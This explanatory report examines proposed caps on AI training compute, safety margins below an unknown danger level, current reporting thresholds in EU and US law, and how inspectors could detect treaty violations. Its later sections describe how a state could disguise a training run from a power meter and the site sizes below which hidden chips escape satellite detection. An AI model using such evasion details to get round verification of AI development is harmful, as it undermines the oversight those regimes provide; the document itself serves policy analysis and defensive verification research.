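# Safety Margins in AI Training Compute Limits and the Time Needed to Detect Evasion

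## Training compute and limits on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Few organisations own enough specialised chips for that, so lawmakers have used training compute to limit some rules to the most capable AI systems. Some researchers and campaign groups propose going further, with an international agreement that bars anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. No government has adopted such a limit, and whether one would work depends largely on how fast a state that broke the agreement could train a dangerous model and how fast the other parties could find out and stop it.

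### What a training run consumes

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The parameters start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network text in short pieces, or tokens. The network predicts the next token, and the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this in parallel for weeks or months. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely.

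In the most common kind of network, each training token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training compute is therefore about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that train general-purpose models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

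An outsider who knows nothing about the model can instead estimate its training compute from the hardware. The guidelines give the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is their peak speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), and U is their utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieve. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

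Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, or about 10^15 FLOP/s at peak. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Dividing a limit written in FLOP by this figure gives the number of H100-equivalents someone would have to own or hide to reach the limit in a year.

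| Training compute | H100s for a run of one year | H100s for a run of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 | about 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 | about 32,000 |

Estimates of training time depend a good deal on the assumed utilisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an example treaty. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. That requires each chip to run continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s, its full peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would need about five years. The 730-day figure is not unreasonable, because an H100's rated speed roughly doubles when it works with less precise numbers, and 50% utilisation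 at that speed gives the same result. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to a less precise number format gets more countable FLOP from the same machine.

A limit in FLOP also has to specify which operations count. For the largest models, the Commission's rule includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in fine-tuning as well as pre-training. If a developer has one model write 100 private training examples for another and keeps the best 10, the compute used to write all 100 counts. The rule excludes safety tests, failed experiments, exploratory research that teaches the staff a better method, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another. It allows the final estimate to be off by up to 30%. These allowances are reasonable for a reporting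 requirement, but some would be loopholes in a prohibition. Developers use exploratory research to learn how to get more capability from less compute, and distillation gives a new model much of what its parent learned without counting the parent's training compute.

### Why regulators count compute at all

Limits on training compute are motivated by concern about what models can do. A rule could in principle limit those capabilities directly, but MIRI argues that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which is too late if the model is dangerous enough. Training compute can be estimated earlier. A developer has to reserve chips and budget for electricity months ahead, so it knows roughly how large a run will be before the run begins and is unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident.

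Compute also leaves physical traces. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, quote an earlier description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can in principle count them and check what they are being used for. Another advantage of measuring compute is that it tracks spending. MIRI estimated that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a limit near that level would not affect hobbyists or most university groups.

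The link between compute and capability is the weaker part of the case. It rests on scaling laws. Researchers have observed across many training runs that, with methods and data held fixed, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. But nobody can reliably infer from prediction error whether a model can design a pathogen or do AI research unaided. Methods and data also change, and a well-designed model can outperform a poorly designed one trained with far more compute. Developers now also gain some capability after pre-training, or by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and the relation between FLOP and capability is less well understood in these cases.

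Specialists are split on using training compute as a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Some respondents liked training compute because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others expected developers to game it, or any given number to become outdated quickly. Respondents widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

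That judgement weakens the case for a prohibition more than the case for a reporting rule. A reporting rule uses compute only to decide what to examine more closely, while a prohibition bans training on the basis of compute alone. Defenders of a prohibition can answer that the closer examination comes after training, when the harm may already be possible. This seems right, but the answer holds only if the limit is so far below the dangerous level of compute that errors in using compute as a proxy for danger matter little.

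### Reporting thresholds now in law

Existing laws use training compute only to set reporting thresholds. A developer may train above the threshold but takes on duties such as notifying an authority or publishing a risk assessment. A cap is an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. An agreement can include both, as in MIRI's draft, where monitoring begins well below the cap.

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the thresholds for the most advanced models, at 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

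The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and to give notice then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. If the estimate does not exceed that threshold, the developer must keep tracking the compute it actually uses. The notice states the compute to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated, and the developer may attach an argument that its model, exceptionally, is not a systemic risk. According to the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

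The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The article also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The Act lets the Commission amend it without new legislation.

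California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a more recent summary in the National Law Review gives the same figure. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a competent authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. None of these rules requires developers to give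 notice before a training run begins, so the Californian threshold is less useful than the European one as an early signal.

New York has followed California in setting its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An executive order by President Biden had required reports on runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

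All these laws rely on the developer's own calculation of its training compute. California's statute comes closest to treating this as a weakness. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour ones that a developer can apply before training and that other parties can verify. A government can summon a company if its estimate looks wrong. Countries that had agreed on a cap would have no such power over one another, so they would need checks that do not depend on the honesty of the party being inspected.

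### No cap in force

As of October 2026, caps on training compute exist only in proposals. Scholefield and colleagues found that most draft international agreements would regulate models above a training compute threshold, which is generally lower than the thresholds in the laws above. They also found that a few drafts would ban development above a second threshold.

The United States took two steps on AI in September 2026, neither of which, as announced, includes a cap on training compute. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external audits, which the Associated Press described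 in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

If governments adopted a cap on training compute, a state that broke it would still need time to train its model, and the other parties would need time to notice, confirm the evidence and act. The cap has to be low enough that they can do so before the training run ends. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system requires 10^26 FLOP. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would need about 289 days to train it. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the run crosses it on the third day, which leaves the other parties about 286 days to find and stop it. If the cap is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the run stays under it for almost five months, and only 145 days remain. A lower cap gives the other parties more time, but it also rules out every useful model that needs more compute than the cap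 allows.

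## What a safety margin in a compute cap is

A cap on training compute can prevent a dangerous system only if it lies below the danger level, which is the lowest training compute at which someone could build such a system with the methods of the day. The safety margin is the factor by which the cap lies below that level:

safety margin = danger level / cap

With a danger level of 10^26 FLOP and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 100. If the margin were 1, the largest legal run would be just large enough to be dangerous, and if it were below 1, a developer could build the dangerous system without breaking the rule. Nobody can calculate the margin of a real cap, because nobody knows the danger level. If it is somewhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has a margin between 10 and 10,000.

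### What uses up the margin

Negotiators need a margin partly because their estimate of the danger level may be too high. They also need one because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, which lowers the danger level while the cap stays fixed. A third reason is that a violator who crosses the cap keeps training until somebody notices, confirms the evidence and acts.

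The same margin has to cover all of these. Suppose negotiators put the danger level at 10^26 FLOP, set the cap at 10^24 and believe they have a margin of 100. If the true danger level is ten times lower than they think, the margin is only 10. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses past trends to put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. At that rate, two years of progress divide the margin by nine, leaving 1.1. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents, who needed about 286 days to get from the cap to the danger level in the earlier example, would now need about eight hours.

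Ignorance and algorithmic progress both divide the danger level by some factor, so a margin ten times larger withstands an error ten times larger. Delay depends instead on the difference between the danger level and the cap, which is the computation a violator still has to perform. In the same example, a margin of 2 gave the other parties 145 days, a margin of 10 would give them 260, and a margin of 100 gave them 286. Margins above 10 add little time because the violator already has to perform nearly all of the 10^26 FLOP. The reasons for setting a cap far below the suspected danger level therefore have to be mainly ignorance and algorithmic progress.

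### Two kinds of headroom

People who say that a cap leaves "headroom" may mean either of two things. One is the room between the cap and the danger level, which is the safety margin. The other is the room between the cap and the least compute that useful AI needs. To keep them apart, call the second one working headroom:

working headroom = cap / minimum compute for useful AI

The safety margin multiplied by the working headroom equals the danger level divided by the useful minimum, wherever the cap is set. Moving the cap therefore only trades one for the other. If useful AI needs 10^22 FLOP and danger begins at 10^26, a cap of 10^24 gives a factor of 100 on each side. Raising the cap to 10^25 increases the working headroom to a factor of 1,000 and cuts the safety margin to a factor of 10. Working headroom may affect whether countries want to stay in an agreement, but it doesn't make a training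 run at the cap safe.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI's draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, contains the most fully argued low cap. It sets three thresholds. It bans training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and using more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which the treaty defines to include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods from an approved list. The treaty imposes no duties on runs below 10^22 FLOP.

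The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these downloadable models but feasible to stop them from making large modifications.

MIRI's argument for these numbers starts from the aim that the world should have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would waste a great deal of value.

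The next premise is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) or an AI that can do AI research unaided. Scaling laws relate compute to prediction error, but a forecaster would still need to link prediction error to dangerous abilities. MIRI mentions two possible links: how hard it is to distinguish a model's output from a person's, and the correlation between compute and scores on tests of ability. The second helps only if the tests resemble real work. Neither gives a precise forecast while methods and data are improving quickly. MIRI adds that solid predictions might become possible if a halt really did freeze methods and data. Some of the margin kept because of this uncertainty would then be unnecessary, and the parties would have grounds to raise the cap.

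MIRI also argues that current frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. Companies have said they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help towards biological or chemical weapons, and there are anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI development inside companies. Testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, so models could be more capable than tests show. MIRI thinks it plausible that AI could carry out frontier AI research unaided within a couple of years, and points to OpenAI's stated plan to develop an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

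MIRI concludes from these premises that the parties should be cautious, like a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who should brake hard. It also allows for the one or two years it expected to pass before the agreement took effect. By then, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same compute at the time of writing.

I find this a good argument for a low cap, but it does not single out 10^24.

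The same premises would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP. The choice of 10^24 comes from experience with existing models. Scher and colleagues note that it is slightly below the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP that was near the state of the art in August 2025, and they expect models below the cap to be safe with the methods of that time. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay that proposes a much higher cap, puts frontier systems at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. MIRI holds that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If that is right, the danger level was probably above 10^26 FLOP, and the proposed cap had a safety margin of roughly a factor of 100 or more. This lower bound is uncertain, because testers may have missed abilities that the models already had and someone else might use the same compute better.

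MIRI describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The monitored level is a further gamble that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even if someone finds better methods through forbidden research.

#### A cap below the existing frontier

Setting the cap below the level developers have already reached is unusual for AI rules, but there are precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warship size required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. MIRI's cap therefore limits new training and leaves the most capable existing models in use.

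The cap is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. A commenter on MIRI's post noted this and suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility. MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis.

#### The small weight given to monitoring

MIRI acknowledges that a higher cap would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. However, it gave this little priority. Its treaty requires chips in clusters larger than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small.

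This choice has a better defence than the one MIRI gives. Other countries most need to catch a run that reaches the danger level, and the size of that run does not depend on the cap. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a violator has to perform 10^26 FLOP whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^25. A lower cap does make the smallest violation harder to see, and it gives inspectors more sites to watch and more harmless violations to pursue.

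The difficulty returns if the danger level is low. Another reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, would be enough for a superintelligence. No inspectorate could enforce a cap below that, and the reader concluded that a plan should not depend on one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible before the other parts of enforcement do. So there is a lowest enforceable cap, and if the danger level is near or below it, setting a larger margin gives no protection.

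### Caps in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four specify compute limits, and the other four focus on verification without setting numerical limits.

| Proposal | Cap on training | Reporting, monitoring or licensing from | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | none |
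| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, but see below | none given | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The figures for Scher and colleagues and for Aguirre match the original texts. The figure for Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) is less certain. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of the thresholds that regulatory proposals often cite, and says that crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny", which is less than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may reflect what the group had in mind, but it is safer to read 10^25 as an illustration than as a cap they derived. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

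The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so their margins differ by up to a factor of 1,000. If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP, the lowest cap has a margin of 100, a cap of 10^25 has a margin of 10, and the highest cap would allow a run at ten times the danger level. If the danger level is 10^28 FLOP, even the highest cap has a margin of 10.

None of these authors estimates the danger level, but their proposals imply different views of it. Aguirre suggests that about 10^25 FLOP may mark the boundary between systems that compete with people and systems that surpass them, yet he proposes a cap a hundred times higher because he wants it to prevent something more extreme, a runaway growth of AI capability into superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent general AI powerful enough to cause serious social disruption or acute risks. He leaves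 those systems to other rules, including strict legal liability for developers and licences that depend on a safety case. His cap on speed limits how fast a trained model can run.

Aguirre says he chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more compute than any model had been trained with when he wrote, and that he would adjust the cap as people learn more. MIRI also set its cap relative to the existing frontier, but below it. People had already used models trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's cap, which gave some evidence that such models were safe. Aguirre's cap would let developers build models with nearly 10^27 FLOP, which no one had experience with, and find out whether they were safe by building them.

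Miotti and colleagues also combine their cap with other rules. According to Aguirre, their plan would channel all frontier development through a single international body and add categorical prohibitions. A high cap is easier to defend when other rules cover training runs below it, but the agreement then depends on whether countries can verify compliance with those rules.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. They call for a "substantial safety margin" until the science improves, because such tests are imprecise, but they do not say how large it should be. Their method would reduce the margin needed for algorithmic progress, provided that regulators can act quickly. That may be hard under MIRI's draft treaty. The head of its technical body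 can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council. The margin therefore has to cover algorithmic progress for as long as a deadlock might last.

### What a low cap gives up

Every reduction in the cap rules out some models that would have been safe and useful. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets.

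The treaty limits the loss in two ways. First, people may keep using existing models, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers may train them further within the post-training limit. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion more tokens, which would add a good deal of recent knowledge. Second, the treaty's technical body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above the cap. These exceptions reduce the loss but can also shrink the margin. They are safe only if the resulting model is too narrow to become dangerous at a level of compute where a general model might.

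Aguirre argues that the loss would be small in any case, because people have barely begun to use existing systems. He adds that many of the best tools for prediction, speech or images are specialised models that need far less compute, and that developers can combine several limited systems into a capable one that people still control. This argument is persuasive for his own cap of 10^27 FLOP, which was above everything then in use, but weaker for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would stop anyone from training a new general model at the scale of current frontier models.

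Lowering a cap from 10^27 to 10^24 prevents a catastrophe only if the danger level is between the two at some point during the agreement, or is so close above 10^27 that nobody could stop a violator in time. The lower cap is worth having if the probability of either, multiplied by the harm from a catastrophe, exceeds the value of the models it rules out.

Scher and colleagues argue that the stakes are enough to justify the lower cap. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and governments do not tolerate anything near that risk in other fields. But that estimate covers AI in general, while choosing between two caps requires an estimate of the chance that the danger level lies between them. Someone who thinks crossing the danger level would probably cause extinction would prefer the lower cap even if that chance were small. If they instead expected a dangerous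 system to need 10^29 FLOP and algorithmic progress to be slow, they would see mostly drawbacks in the lower cap.

### Whether compute tracks danger well enough

All of this assumes that training compute is a useful indicator of danger. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere, which develops language models, cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. The paper argues partly that data, design and post-training also affect what a model can do, as noted earlier. It adds that risk depends on factors an operation count omits, such as what the training data contain, where people use the model and what its developers have done to make it safe. MIRI accepts much of this and cites Hooker (2024) on the uncertain relation between compute and risk, capability gains outside pre-training and ambiguities in how to count compute. Aguirre calls a compute limit a somewhat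 blunt tool because it uses compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Differences in data quality and model design undermine a cap less than they seem to. The danger level is the lowest compute at which anyone could build a dangerous system with the best methods and data available at the time, so it already accounts for these differences. If a skilled team can do with 10^25 FLOP what an average team does with 10^26, the skilled team's compute determines the danger level. These differences do make the danger level harder to estimate, which calls for a larger margin. They matter most for caps close to the suspected danger level, where a tenfold error would leave no margin.

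Gains from post-training, or from running a finished model for longer, are harder to cover with a margin because they add little or nothing to the compute of a new training run. MIRI's draft caps post-training separately and restricts research into better methods, but it does not cap the compute people use to run permitted models. Scher and colleagues say controls on use would be more invasive, and they give this as a reason to halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run.

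The objection about data and use is stronger. A small model trained on pathogen data could help someone make a weapon with far less compute than any proposed cap allows, while a much larger model might be harmless if used carefully. Aguirre allows for this by suggesting stricter rules for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and does not act on its own. Defenders of a cap can reply that it mainly targets general systems that their developers cannot control, which could do harm before anyone decides where to use them. Readers who doubt that this is the main danger have less reason to accept a cap.

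Defenders also argue that the alternatives are weak. Al Ramiah and colleagues observe that tests for dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers that testers have thought of, whereas a compute limit also applies to unknown ones. MIRI adapted its list of the advantages of compute from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of considerations for the EU AI Act. That law uses compute only to set a reporting threshold, so the same advantages have to justify a much heavier burden under a cap.

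## How long it takes to find and confirm a violation

In the examples so far, the other parties had up to 286 days to find and stop a run by a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can work. The detection delay is the time it takes somebody to notice a credible sign of the violation, such as an alarm from a meter or a tip from an employee. The response delay that follows includes the time needed to confirm the sign, attribute the violation, and decide what to do. Confirmation is necessary because meters give false alarms and informants make mistakes. Attribution means establishing whose chips are involved and whether a government ordered the run or merely failed to notice it.

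Inspectors can usually attribute a violation at a declared site easily because they know who operates it, but at a hidden site every step can be slow. Nobody has timed these steps for a compute cap, because no cap has ever been in force. Nuclear inspections provide the closest thing to a tested standard.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It bases its schedule for these checks on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could build a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

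The agency then estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if its plants and staff were ready. The agency uses this estimate to help set its timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should detect that a significant quantity has gone missing.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
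| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors who want to notice a loss within a month have to check the stock about once a month. The IAEA has therefore traditionally verified fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium monthly, spent fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

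Meeting these goals does not guarantee a warning in time. A state with plutonium metal could make it into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, well before the next monthly inspection. The inspections may still deter the state, because it can expect to be caught within weeks. The IAEA inspects less often once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The plutonium in spent fuel is unusable until a reprocessing plant separates it, so missing fuel is less urgent if there is no hidden plant.

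The same reasoning applies to a compute cap. The danger level replaces the significant quantity, and the conversion time becomes the time the available chips would need to do that much computation. If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP and utilisation is 40%, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 289 days, one with 100,000 needs 29 days, and one with a million needs less than three. Quarterly visits might be enough for the first site. The second would need a visit every week or two, and the third would need continuous monitoring. The weak point is that nobody knows the danger level and better methods keep lowering it, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

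A schedule of this kind also covers only what inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, while the agency found nothing wrong with the declared material. Finding hidden facilities is a separate problem, and for chips it is much harder than inspecting known ones.

### Declared sites

Most proposals for monitoring declared sites use several methods at once, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, using methods such as records kept by the chips themselves, sensors outside the chips, inspectors, reruns of declared workloads and programmes for whistleblowers. Layering helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. For example, staff could still report an operator who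 had tampered with the chips' records.

Records on the chips and interviews with staff share a weakness, however, because the operator controls the chips and employs the staff. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore tested a power meter on the site's electricity supply, a device that an inspectorate could own and seal.

Training makes a site's power draw rise and fall about once a second, because in each step the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, normally has no such regular cycle. The frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track a signal as its frequency changes.

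The researchers had no measurements from a working data centre, so they simulated the readings. In each simulation, one large job used 90% of the power for AI, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was either inference, as the operator had declared, or hidden training. Their program had to classify the large job as one or the other from five minutes of readings.

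When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them and raised false alarms in 1% of the cases with no training run. A simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training, most of them at several strengths. In 43 of the 46 settings, the program still caught at least 95% of runs within five minutes. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods. But a large run lasts for weeks, so an inspectorate can combine weak evidence from many periods. With that disguise, the program flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

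The other 13% of runs escaped, and longer observation would not have caught many more of them. In 25 of the 200 runs simulated with this disguise, evidence did not accumulate, so the test would never have flagged them. A second day should therefore not be expected to catch 87% of the runs that the first day missed.

In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same prediction error by 93%, or by 81% after the researchers tuned the training settings for the disguised run. If the 93% increase applied to a dangerous system, the violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 558 days instead of 289 to match an undisguised run of 10^26 FLOP. Even if the disguise fooled the meter, inspectors would then have almost nine more months to find the run by other means.

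These results are promising, but they come from a simulation. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They measured the 93% penalty on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and do not know whether it holds at larger scales. They also looked only at the usual kind of training, in which all chips work in step, and did not test every disguise. They suggest that a second meter elsewhere on the site would counter the most important disguise they left out.

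The meter detects the regular cycle that training produces, but processing a large batch of requests offline can produce a similar one, and so can the power management built into some chips. Someone therefore still has to confirm that training caused an alarm. The meter also cannot measure the size of a run, so under a cap of 10^24 FLOP it would respond even when a site was legally training many smaller models. It is best suited to sites whose operators have declared that they do no training at all.

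A day's delay matters more at larger sites. One day of training completes about a third of a 10^26 FLOP run at a site with a million H100-equivalents, but a negligible part of it at a site with 10,000.

### Hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from leaving monitored channels, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute below which the available measures stop working. They find no sharp breaking point for the first two, because inspectors can watch each known chip separately and only a few companies make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If those two tasks succeed, the hidden stock cannot grow after an agreement begins, so inspectors need to search only for chips hidden beforehand.

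The search starts to fail when a site has fewer than around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to get rid of the same amount of heat, which usually takes a cooling plant that looks too big for the building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and at a hundredth, nothing on the outside distinguishes the site.

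| H100-equivalents at one site | Power draw | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 29 days | good |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 289 days | fairly good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | about 8 years | much lower |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | about 80 years | very low |

By coincidence, sites too small for satellites to recognise would also need most of a year or longer to reach a danger level of 10^26 FLOP. If the danger level were 10^25 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in 289 days, and satellites would probably not detect the site.

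The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in the study's sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than published methods can.

The 10 MW figure may also be optimistic, because recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, maps large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. It identified sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that some sites would be too obscure to appear in any news report or database,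 and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. These are American sites whose owners mostly have no reason to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on the same project, recommends using satellite images alongside other methods.

Investigators can also check electricity records. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is hard to miss on a power grid. They add that a state might be able to generate that much power covertly, since some naval reactors produce comparable amounts. A 10 MW load is ambiguous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power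 day and night. Grid records can give investigators a list of candidate sites, but they need other evidence to narrow it down.

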